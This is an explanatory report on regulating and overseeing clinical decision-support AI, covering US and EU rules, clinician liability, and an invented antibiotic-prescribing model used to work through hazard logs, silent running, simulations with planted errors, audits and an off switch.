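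Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it now puts innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and suggested diagnoses may harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without seeking public comment.

Both sides' arguments depend on how many errors a tool prevents and how many it causes, but a developer whose tool is exempt from device review may have measured neither. Lighter rules are easier to defend for a tool that matches patients to a published guideline, which a doctor can check, than for a new risk score, whose accuracy no doctor can judge from one patient.

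### US transparency rules for predictive tools

Separate rules give hospitals some information about predictive tools, whether or not the tools are medical devices. ASTP/ONC, the US health department's technology office, certifies electronic health record systems and other health software. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

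The HTI-1 rule requires developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified software to disclose how they developed, trained and validated those tools. People often call this information a "model card". The rule does not cover a chatbot that a doctor opens separately in a browser.

ASTP/ONC now proposes to remove the model card requirements entirely. The change is one of the revisions in its proposed HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which would revise seven of the programme's 60 certification criteria and remove 34. The agency still listed the rule as a proposal in late August 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their existing disclosures in place until the rule is final.

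The agency gives two reasons, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*: nobody has shown that model cards are clinically useful, and the White House wants less regulation of AI. The first reason is plausible at the bedside, where few doctors would read a technical summary between patients. A hospital's purchasing team is more likely to read one. Before the hospital installs a tool on a children's ward, for example, the team could learn that the developer tested it only on adults. If the requirements disappear, hospitals will probably have to negotiate for this information in their contracts, which is easier for a large hospital system than for a rural clinic.

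### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the United States, a developer can avoid device regulation partly by making review possible. The European Union instead makes human oversight a requirement for systems that it does regulate. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. To the extent appropriate, those people must be able to:

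- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

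An AI system counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess under device law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this category covers the vast majority of medical AI, including decision support software that qualifies as a device. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the category. The European Parliament had proposed applying the AI requirements through device law alone, but the final compromise kept both the AI rules and the device rules.

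Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Emergency triage systems are also on the stand-alone list, so the earlier date may apply to some of them.

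The requirements could still change before 2028. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law already provides equal protection. According to Taylor Wessing, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy.

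The table compares both sets of rules with the six conditions that a review must meet to stop an error.

| Condition | US: fourth criterion and FDA guidance | EU: Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician looks at the output | No specific requirement | The clinician must be able to monitor the system |
| The clinician has independent information | The output should flag missing or unexpected data | The clinician must be able to understand the system's limits |
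| The clinician has time | Urgent tools remain devices | The hospital must provide support, but no minimum time |
| The clinician can recognise the error | The developer should explain the basis for the advice | The clinician must have training and be able to interpret the output |
| The clinician has authority to override | No specific requirement | The hospital must choose people with authority |
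| The clinician bears no penalty for overriding | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

The EU rules come closer to the conditions for meaningful oversight that Duke Health summarises, because they cover authority and the ability to intervene as well as knowledge. They are weakest on time, since a hospital could give a well-trained doctor full authority but only an hour to review 200 outputs.

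Making users aware of automation bias may also achieve little. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, trained physicians still did worse when given flawed advice. A developer might try to meet Article 14's requirement with a paragraph in the manual, or with an experiment showing that users catch planted errors. The experiment would be much better evidence, but the article does not specify it.

### Liability for following and for overriding advice

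Neither set of rules protects a clinician who overrides the tool, so the penalty for doing so depends partly on malpractice law. Courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. According to HealthExec's summary of a *JAMA* analysis by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II and colleagues, a doctor may face a lawsuit if a patient comes to harm after the doctor rejects a tool's recommendation of standard care or follows its recommendation of non-standard care.

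In both situations, doctors take on legal risk when they depart from standard care. They therefore have a reason to use a tool mainly to confirm what they would normally do, even if its unusual recommendations are sometimes better. Price and colleagues expect this to change gradually. They think courts will probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for non-standard care well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

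In the case of the flagged thyroid nodule, the doctor who overrode the flag met the standard of care if a competent endocrinologist would have called the nodule a cyst. But the flag remains in the record, and a patient whose cancer was diagnosed late can cite it in a lawsuit. Being sued takes time and money and causes worry, even if the court finds in the doctor's favour. The doctor may therefore have a stronger incentive to accept the flag than the law alone would justify.

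Courts have decided too few cases to settle the law. A liability review excerpted by Ethical Psychology calls the signals from cases about software errors "somewhat faint", so it also analyses which features of an AI tool raise or lower legal risk. Doctors have to act before the law is clear. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) states that physicians both are and feel legally responsible for protecting patients from harmful AI outputs.

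### How responsibility ends up with the clinician

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator of an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the aircraft.

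The idea fits a doctor who has 30 seconds per alert and doesn't know the tool's weaknesses, because that doctor has little real control and blaming them would not make the next patient safer. It fits less well when a doctor has the scan, enough time and full authority but still signs off an obvious error. That doctor had real control and deserves some of the blame. There have also been too few court cases to say that judges blame clinicians unfairly in practice.

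*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes how national bodies such as the FDA review some tools and hospitals test some in their own wards, but both leave the remaining problems to clinicians. The Regulatory Review recounts one of Price's examples, a pneumonia algorithm that worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's environment. A second hospital could discover this by testing the algorithm on several hundred of its own X-rays, but a doctor looking at one X-ray could not. Hospitals without the money or staff to test tools rely on their doctors instead.

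Price's short-term remedy is to give clinicians a defined task and the means to do it. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguishes kindly explaining a result to a patient from checking whether it is accurate. Both are useful, but a hospital that wants clinicians to check accuracy has to give them time and training. He also wants hospitals to monitor how well the clinician and the tool perform together.

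In their *Lancet* article on who is really in the loop, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose shifting legal responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also want community-owned bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, and clinical discussions in which AI is one of several perspectives. The case for institutional liability is that developers and hospitals choose the tool, the staffing and the screen layout, so they can prevent more errors than an individual doctor can. But a clinician with no liability might have less reason to check the tool's advice. Shared liability could preserve some of that incentive and give hospitals a financial reason to allow enough time for checking.

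### Approving tools for clinicians to rely on

A different proposal is to approve well-tested tools for use without a review of every output. Price argues that this would improve access, because a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check each answer is useless in a town without one. According to The Regulatory Review, Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate such tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once a tool is in use.

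*Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises device makers, argues that manufacturers use clinician review to pass risk to users and keep their products in a lower regulatory class. It says manufacturers with enough evidence should claim that clinicians can "rely" on an output, and cites the company Skin Analytics as proof that this is possible. That claim would need stronger evidence than an instruction to review the output. It would also show more clearly that the manufacturer vouches for the output, but courts would still have to decide how much this protects the doctor.

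Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in tasks such as diagnosis and the management of chronic disease. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the opening of that essay as posted on the Khosla Ventures website, adds that humans who try to correct an AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. Khosla's firm invests in technology companies, so he may have a financial interest in the conclusion.

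In several trials, physicians with a model scored lower than the model alone, but those trials gave the model the relevant facts in writing. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. It also cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Physicians' views matter for adoption, but they are not evidence about which arrangement is safer. epocrates notes that payment rules have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability are still based on having a human supervisor.

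The proposal is easier to assess for a narrow task. Oxipit, a client of Hardian Health, makes software with European certification that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists read the remaining X-rays as usual, and a person regularly audits a sample of the software's reports. This arrangement keeps a human on the loop without requiring radiologists to stay alert through hundreds of normal images.

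The main danger is an abnormal X-ray that the software reports as normal, because no radiologist will see it unless it falls in the audit sample. The audit has to be large enough to detect rare misses. Suppose the software clears 400 X-rays a day and a radiologist audits 5% of them, or 20. To be 95% confident that the software misses an important abnormality in fewer than one in 1,000 cleared X-rays, the hospital would need about 3,000 audited reports with no misses. At 20 a day, that would take 150 days, during which the software would have cleared 60,000 X-rays. A hospital would therefore want strong evidence gathered before the launch and a much larger audit in the first weeks.

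## What developers can do before and after release

Suppose a developer builds a language model into the electronic prescribing system of an English hospital. When a doctor starts an antibiotic order, the software reads the patient's notes, allergies, kidney function and laboratory results, and the hospital's antibiotic guideline. It suggests a drug, a dose and a length of treatment, or advises against an antibiotic. The hospital's doctors receive about 100 suggestions a day, and 5% of them are wrong. The product and its numbers are invented.

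Some of the precautions this developer can take are required in at least one country. Others are recommended by an official body or by researchers, and a few are supported only by the evidence about how clinicians handle advice.

### Two entries in a hazard log

The developer first has to work out how the product could hurt someone. NHS standards require a hazard log for this. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the log as a formal record of each hazard, its possible clinical impact, the controls and the final assessment of risk. Two entries for the antibiotic tool might look like this.

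| | Wrong suggestion accepted | Missing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | The tool suggests co-amoxiclav, which contains a penicillin, for a patient with a penicillin allergy, and the doctor prescribes it | A blood culture grows bacteria that resist the patient's antibiotic, the tool shows no prompt, and the doctor continues the drug |
| **Causes** | Only a scanned letter mentions the allergy; the doctor assumes that the software has checked | The result arrived after the tool last ran, or the link to the laboratory failed |
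| **Worst likely harm** | Fatal allergic reaction | Death from an untreated bloodstream infection |
| **Control in the software** | The tool makes no suggestion until someone has confirmed the patient's allergies during this admission | Each new laboratory result makes the tool run again, and the screen shows when it last ran |
| **Control on the ward** | A pharmacist checks allergies before the first dose, during working hours | The laboratory telephones the ward about every positive blood culture |
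| **Doctor's review** | The doctor checks the suggestion | No control, because there is no suggestion to check |
| **Evidence needed** | Software tests with the allergy in unusual places; the share of doctors who reject this suggestion in a simulation | Software tests with the laboratory link cut; the laboratory's call records; the share of doctors who notice the result in a simulation |

It would be a mistake for a developer to lower the risk score in the first entry on the grounds that a clinician will review the suggestion. *Risk Controls*, from the National Clinical Informatics Service for Scotland, classes a control as strong if it designs the cause out of the product, and as medium if it builds protection into the software or the surrounding process. Warnings and training are weak controls because they rely on users and their competence. A clinician's review belongs with the weak controls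 because it relies entirely on the user. The Scottish service also leaves a control out of the risk score until someone has supplied evidence that it is in place.

A hospital can easily show that a doctor sees every suggestion before signing the order, but that does not prove that the review catches errors. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control is effective as well as implemented.

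If doctors rejected 90% of the five wrong suggestions a day, one would reach a patient every two days. If they rejected 40%, three would reach patients every day, six times as many. The experiments with wrong advice found rejection rates close to both figures, so the developer has to measure the rate for this tool and its users.

### The standards behind the log

England has two standards for clinical risk in health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. Both involve a clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for the risk assessment. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the manufacturer must give the hospital its clinical safety case report, which sets out the risks, the controls in the product and any controls the hospital must supply. The hospital then assesses the risks on its own wards.

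NHS England is inconsistent about how binding these standards are. Its guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls the work legally required. The supporting information for its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* is more exact: health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. The law has allowed information standards that organisations must comply with since July 2025, and since February 2026 such standards can also bind IT suppliers. Future versions of the two standards will probably use these powers. Suppliers already have little choice but to comply with DCB0129 because, as Shahidipour notes, NHS buyers routinely check for it.

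The current versions of both standards date from 2018. In focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants named AI governance as a critical gap and wanted stronger monitoring after release. According to NHS England's standards directory entry for DCB0160, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), that standard remains active, and a consultation on revising both closed on 11 September 2026.

The antibiotic tool falls under DCB0129 because it is part of a prescribing system. If the developer sold the same model as a separate medical device, such as an app on the doctor's phone, the NHS standards would not apply, although a wrong suggestion would be just as dangerous. ISO 14971 would still apply, but the hospital would get less information, because the manufacturer has to disclose the remaining risks but can keep the rest of its risk file private.

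IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, covers use error, which is anything a user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. One example is the doctor who prescribes co-amoxiclav to the allergic patient. The term is meant to avoid blaming the user, because the design is often the cause. Manufacturers who follow the standard identify the situations in which a use error could cause harm, then have typical users work through them with the finished interface. Both international standards are voluntary, but device regulators widely expect manufacturers to meet them.

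### Designing the screen, and what it costs in time

Several design choices could improve the doctor's review, but each takes time. The times below are assumptions for the invented hospital, and a developer would replace them with measurements from the wards.

| Design choice | Basis | Cost per order | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor enters a drug before the suggestion appears | Recommended by Amoei and colleagues | 15 seconds | 25 minutes |
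| The screen shows the facts the tool used and those that were missing | Recommended by the FDA | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| The tool abstains when it is unsure | Inferred from the evidence | 2 minutes with the guideline, in one order in ten | 20 minutes |
| Nothing is selected in advance | Inferred from the evidence | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |

Together they add about 70 minutes of doctors' time a day, or 42 seconds per order.

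Trials have not settled whether doctors decide better when they record their own answer before seeing the tool's suggestion. But the recorded answers let the hospital measure how often the tool corrects or misleads its doctors. The model should not see the doctor's answer, because it may repeat that answer. Busy doctors might type the first drug that comes to mind just to reach the suggestion, which would make the record useless. The method gives no protection when the doctor and the tool make the same mistake. AHRQ warns that clinicians may scrutinise an output less thoroughly if it reinforces what they already suspect.

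The display of inputs has to be short enough to read. For an antibiotic, the doctor mainly needs the allergies, kidney function, weight and culture results, each with its date. The screen should also distinguish between a patient who has no allergies and one who was never asked, because "No allergies recorded" could mean either.

Developers can have the tool abstain when a suggestion is doubtful. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and 25 of the wrong ones are among the 100 it identifies as most doubtful. Withholding those 100 lowers the error rate among the remaining suggestions from 5% to 2.8% (25 of 900), but it also removes 75 correct suggestions. When the tool withholds a suggestion, doctors should see a message that says so and gives the reason, rather than a blank space.

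If developers remove the default selection, doctors who type every dose by hand will sometimes enter 10 mg instead of 100 mg. A reasonable compromise is to make the doctor choose the drug and then let the software fill in the standard dose.

### Silent running

In silent running, the software receives live patient data and records its suggestions, but the treating clinicians do not see them. Amoei and colleagues recommend that buyers secure the right to silent running in their contracts. At 100 orders a day, the hospital would collect 1,000 suggestions in ten days. Infection specialists then judge the doctor's order and the tool's suggestion in each case to provide the counts for a paired-error audit. At ten minutes per case, this takes about 167 hours.

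Silent running also finds faults that a test on old records would miss, such as a laboratory link that fails at midnight or an allergy field that arrives empty from one ward. Doctors make their usual decisions throughout, so developers can compare the system's advice with real care.

Before a silent test begins, the hospital must decide what happens if the tool is right and the doctor is about to harm someone. If specialists read the suggestions only after the patient has gone home, it is too late to act on them, but if they read them live and intervene, the test is no longer silent. One solution is to have a pharmacist see, during care, only the suggestions about an immediate danger, such as a severe allergy, and to count the pharmacist's interventions separately.

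Silent running gives the developer a collection of the tool's actual mistakes on local patients to use in the next test, but it cannot show how doctors respond to a suggestion.

### Testing doctors with the tool

A simulation with planted errors measures how well the clinician's review works as a control, which the hazard log only assumes. Neither the NHS standards nor IEC 62366-1 specifically requires such a simulation, so the case for running one is inferred from the experiments with wrong advice. Official bodies have shown some interest in this kind of work. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, guide manufacturers on human factors in design and testing. HSSIB, the body that investigates patient-safety problems in England, welcomed the idea in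 *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*.

The developer might recruit 60 of the doctors who will use the tool, including junior doctors who work nights, and give each of them 20 patients in a copy of the prescribing system:

1. For six patients the doctor works without the tool, for 12 the suggestion is sound, and for two it is wrong.
2. The wrong suggestions come from silent running. Some name a bad drug, and others fail to mention a resistant culture.
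3. Each patient appears in all three versions for different doctors, so the developer can compare wrong advice with no advice.
4. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, have as little time per order as doctors had on observed night shifts, with telephone calls interrupting them.

The developer sets the pass mark before the test. Each of the 60 doctors makes two decisions with wrong advice, for a total of 120. If they follow the advice in 72 of these, doctors follow wrong advice an estimated 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 68%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because decisions by the same doctor are not independent. In the test, one suggestion in seven is wrong, compared with one in 20 in practice, so the doctors may be more alert than usual. To match the real rate, the developer would have to show each doctor 40 suggestions, two of them wrong.

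A conventional usability test is much smaller. It can reveal a confusing screen, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often doctors catch errors. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If one user in ten would misread a screen, a test with 15 users has a 79% chance of revealing the problem. But if each user saw two wrong suggestions and the group followed 18 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of following wrong suggestions would run from 42% to 75%.

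### The first wards

When doctors begin using the tool to treat patients, the developer should start small and publish what happens. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published by an international group of experts in 2022, covers how to report studies at this stage, between laboratory tests and large trials. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Among other things, researchers should report how users were trained, how closely they followed the recommendations, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. DECIDE-AI does not set a safety standard, so a tool may be dangerous even if the study reports every item.

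The antibiotic tool could start on a few wards on weekdays, with a pharmacist checking every order before the first dose. Of the first 500 suggestions, about 25 would be wrong, and the pharmacist could stop most of those that doctors accepted. The hospital might decide in advance to pause the tool if doctors accept more than half of the 25 wrong suggestions. If doctors' true rate of accepting wrong suggestions were 40%, the hospital would pause the tool unnecessarily about 15% of the time. If the rate were 70%, the hospital would fail to pause it only about 2% of the time.

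The next stage adds evenings and nights, when there may be no pharmacist and fewer senior doctors. Success on weekdays is weak evidence that this stage will be safe, so the hospital needs a new count and a new stopping rule. It could also give the tool to randomly chosen wards first, so that the remaining wards serve as a comparison group with little extra effort.

The National Commission recommends a similar approach for regulators. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a staged authorisation in which selected healthcare providers use a product under additional controls while the manufacturer gathers evidence for full approval. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA has accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, but that this does not immediately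 change the law.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

After release, the easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that doctors follow. But a safe ward and a dangerous one can have the same rate, as in this invented example.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 855 of 950 | 815 of 950 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
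| **All suggestions accepted** | **860 of 1,000** | **860 of 1,000** |

Both wards have an acceptance rate of 86%, but doctors on ward B accept nine times as many wrong suggestions. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. It may rise because the tool has improved or because doctors have stopped checking.

To tell the wards apart, someone has to establish which suggestions were wrong. If specialists audit 400 suggestions chosen at random and 5% are wrong, they will find about 20 errors. If doctors accepted 12 of those, the estimated acceptance rate for wrong suggestions is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The audit would take 67 hours of specialist time, and the hospital still wouldn't know whether its doctors catch most of the tool's errors or only about a fifth. If doctors accepted eight of 20 wrong suggestions in a second audit, the apparent improvement could easily be due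 to chance. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of the estimate would require auditing around 1,850 suggestions, which would take more than 300 hours.

The random audit is inefficient because 380 of the 400 suggestions are sound. If doctors record their own choice before seeing the tool's, the specialists can focus on orders where the two differed. Suppose they differ in 12% of orders, and in a third of those the tool is wrong and the doctor is right. Then 400 disagreements, about a month's worth, would contain about 133 wrong suggestions instead of 20. If doctors adopted 80 of those, or 60%, the interval around that rate would be 52% to 68%. The same audit would also show how often doctors who were wrong at first switched to a correct suggestion from the tool.

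The hospital must select cases by comparing the tool's suggestion with the doctor's first choice, not with the final order. A doctor who switches to the tool's wrong suggestion ends up agreeing with it, so a sample of final disagreements would leave out the cases in which the tool did harm. A sample based on first choices still misses errors that the doctor and the tool share, so the hospital also needs a smaller random audit to find those.

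Amoei and colleagues suggest other reasons to select a case for review, including unsupported citations, answers that change when the model runs again, and rare or urgent illnesses. They want reviewers to check such cases instead of a fixed share of all cases. That should find more errors per hour of review, but the hospital could not estimate its overall error rate from flagged cases alone. Unflagged errors are also likely to look ordinary, and doctors may accept such errors more often.

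Test cases can also show how well doctors catch wrong advice. Airports test security staff by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A hospital cannot safely put a false suggestion in a real patient's record, but it can ask doctors to complete a few invented orders in the training copy of the system. If 50 doctors each complete eight orders, three of which include wrong advice, the hospital observes 150 responses to wrong advice. At four minutes per order, this takes about 27 hours of doctors' time in total. The doctors will know that it is a test, so the results probably show their review at its best, and a poor result would be a serious warning.

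### Incidents, updates and the off switch

Incident reports usually fail to show that a tool influenced a decision. A report button in the prescribing system can fix this by attaching the model's version, the data it received, the exact text of the suggestion, the doctor's first choice and the final order. The exact text is needed because a language model can give a different answer to the same question a week later, so investigators may be unable to reconstruct the suggestion. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A lawsuit or a pattern of rare harm may take longer to appear, so a hospital has reason to keep the logs for years.

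Updating a model can invalidate earlier test results. Suppose a new version reduces errors on a fixed set of 1,000 test cases from 50 to 40, by correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 20. Doctors who have learned the old version's weaknesses have no experience with the 20 new errors. Amoei and colleagues call the general problem "complementarity drift". A model can become more accurate yet complement clinicians less well, because more of its remaining errors are in cases that clinicians also get wrong.

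They recommend a new audit after every material version change, and admit that this will be hardest where suppliers update often. A developer that rents its model from another company should keep using a fixed version and refuse automatic upgrades. It can then rerun the test set for every change, and repeat the simulation only when the suggestions differ noticeably in content or style.

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells regulators in advance which changes it will make and within what limits, so it does not need a new submission for each one. The FDA already uses such plans, and Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the National Commission recommends them for the UK. The plan for the antibiotic tool might allow a revised local guideline but exclude treatment of children. The tool's suggestions can also become wrong without any change to the software,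 because bacteria become resistant and drugs run short.

Amoei and colleagues also want named people to have the power to pause the tool. At the invented hospital, this might be the senior pharmacist on call, who should be able to switch it off at three in the morning without asking the developer or a manager. Ward staff would then need the ordinary guideline within reach. They could rehearse once or twice a year to check whether the switch works and whether doctors can still prescribe without the tool.

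Retiring the tool needs the same preparation, and DCB0160 covers decommissioning as well as use. Doctors who have relied on the tool to notice resistant cultures may wait for prompts that no longer come. This is the second hazard in the hazard log, and it could affect every ward at once. The hospital could announce the date, withdraw the tool one ward at a time, and have pharmacists watch culture results more closely for the first few weeks. It should keep the logs after the supplier's contract ends.

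### Dividing the work with the hospital

The developer cannot do all of this, because only the hospital controls its staffing, training and patient records. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the hospital's part. It has seven elements:

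- policies and a structure for governing AI;
- patient privacy and transparency;
- data security;
- continuing checks on quality;
- confidential, voluntary reporting of safety events;
- assessment of risk and bias;
- training for staff.

Before buying a tool, hospitals should ask how the developer tested it and whether the results apply to their own patients. Afterwards, they should monitor it in proportion to the risk. The guidance is a sensible checklist, but it does not specify how many suggestions to audit or how many accepted errors are too many, so a hospital could adopt all seven elements and still monitor only the acceptance rate.

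The hospital needs people other than the prescribing doctor to oversee the tool. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system. They add compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. The doctor can provide real-time oversight, but noticing that the tool underdoses heavy patients requires someone with the combined data and time set aside to study it.

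A contract can divide these duties. The National Commission recommends that contracts set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, partly so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Amoei and colleagues would make any purchase conditional on access to the logs and a signed account of how the model fails. The contract for the antibiotic tool might read as follows.

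| Duty | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Shares it and updates it after incidents | Adds local hazards and returns new ones |
| Logs | Records every suggestion with its inputs and version | Has full access without asking, and keeps copies |
| Updates | Gives 30 days' notice with test results | Approves or refuses the new version |
| Serious error | Warns every hospital that uses the tool | Reports it with the record attached |
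| Time to review | States how long doctors had in the simulation | Shows that doctors have that long on the wards |

The last row is an inference from the evidence, and hospitals may resist it. A developer could otherwise test the tool with doctors who have four minutes per order, record the review as effective, and sell the tool to a hospital whose doctors have one minute. Duke Health lists time as one of four conditions for meaningful oversight. The NHS standards offer a way to enforce this condition, because the developer can name time in the safety case as a control that the hospital must supply. A developer could abuse this procedure by transferring every difficult control to the hospital, which would then pass it on to the doctors in a training session.

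### Whether the burden keeps useful tools from patients

All this work delays good tools as well as bad ones. The documents for DCB0129 alone often run to more than 30,000 words, according to Safehand's *What is DCB 0129?*, although Safehand is a consultancy that sells help with them. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 65% of industry respondents to the UK Commission found regulation too restrictive or somewhat restrictive, while 77% of the public found it too loose or somewhat loose.

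For the invented product, the silent run takes 167 hours of judging, the simulation takes 80 hours at four minutes per order, and one random audit takes 67 hours. The total is 314 hours, or about half a minute for each of the 36,500 suggestions in the first year. At a small hospital with ten suggestions a day, the same work would take about five minutes per suggestion, which is hard to justify. Small hospitals could share the simulation and most of the judging, and each run only a short silent test to check that the data arrive correctly.

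Developers can also match their effort to the severity of the possible harm and the time a doctor has to check the advice. The NHS focus groups widely supported this tiered approach. The same antibiotic model could need quite different amounts of testing, depending on its use.

| Use of the model | Worst likely harm | Time to check | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests moving a stable patient from a drip to tablets | The infection returns | Hours | Short silent run and a usability test with 15 doctors | A small yearly audit |
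| Suggests the first antibiotic for pneumonia | Death | Up to an hour or so | Full silent run and a simulation with planted errors | Yearly random audit, plus disagreements |
| Suggests treatment for suspected sepsis in the emergency department | Death | Minutes | The same, with interruptions, then a staged release with a comparison group | Monthly audit of disagreements and regular test cases |

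Recording the doctor's choice first makes the least sense in the last row if it delays treatment, though a 15-second delay would rarely matter. The hazard log, the record of each suggestion and the off switch are easy enough to keep in every row.

The developer usually makes the first judgement about which tier applies, and saves money by choosing a low one. The National Commission found that many manufacturers of AI devices place their own products in the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. It also found that some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration. Doctors' use of a tool also changes after release. Those who like its suggestions for stable patients may start to consult it about a patient with sepsis, for whom nobody has tested it. Someone at the hospital could detect this by checking the logs to see which patients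 the suggestions were for.
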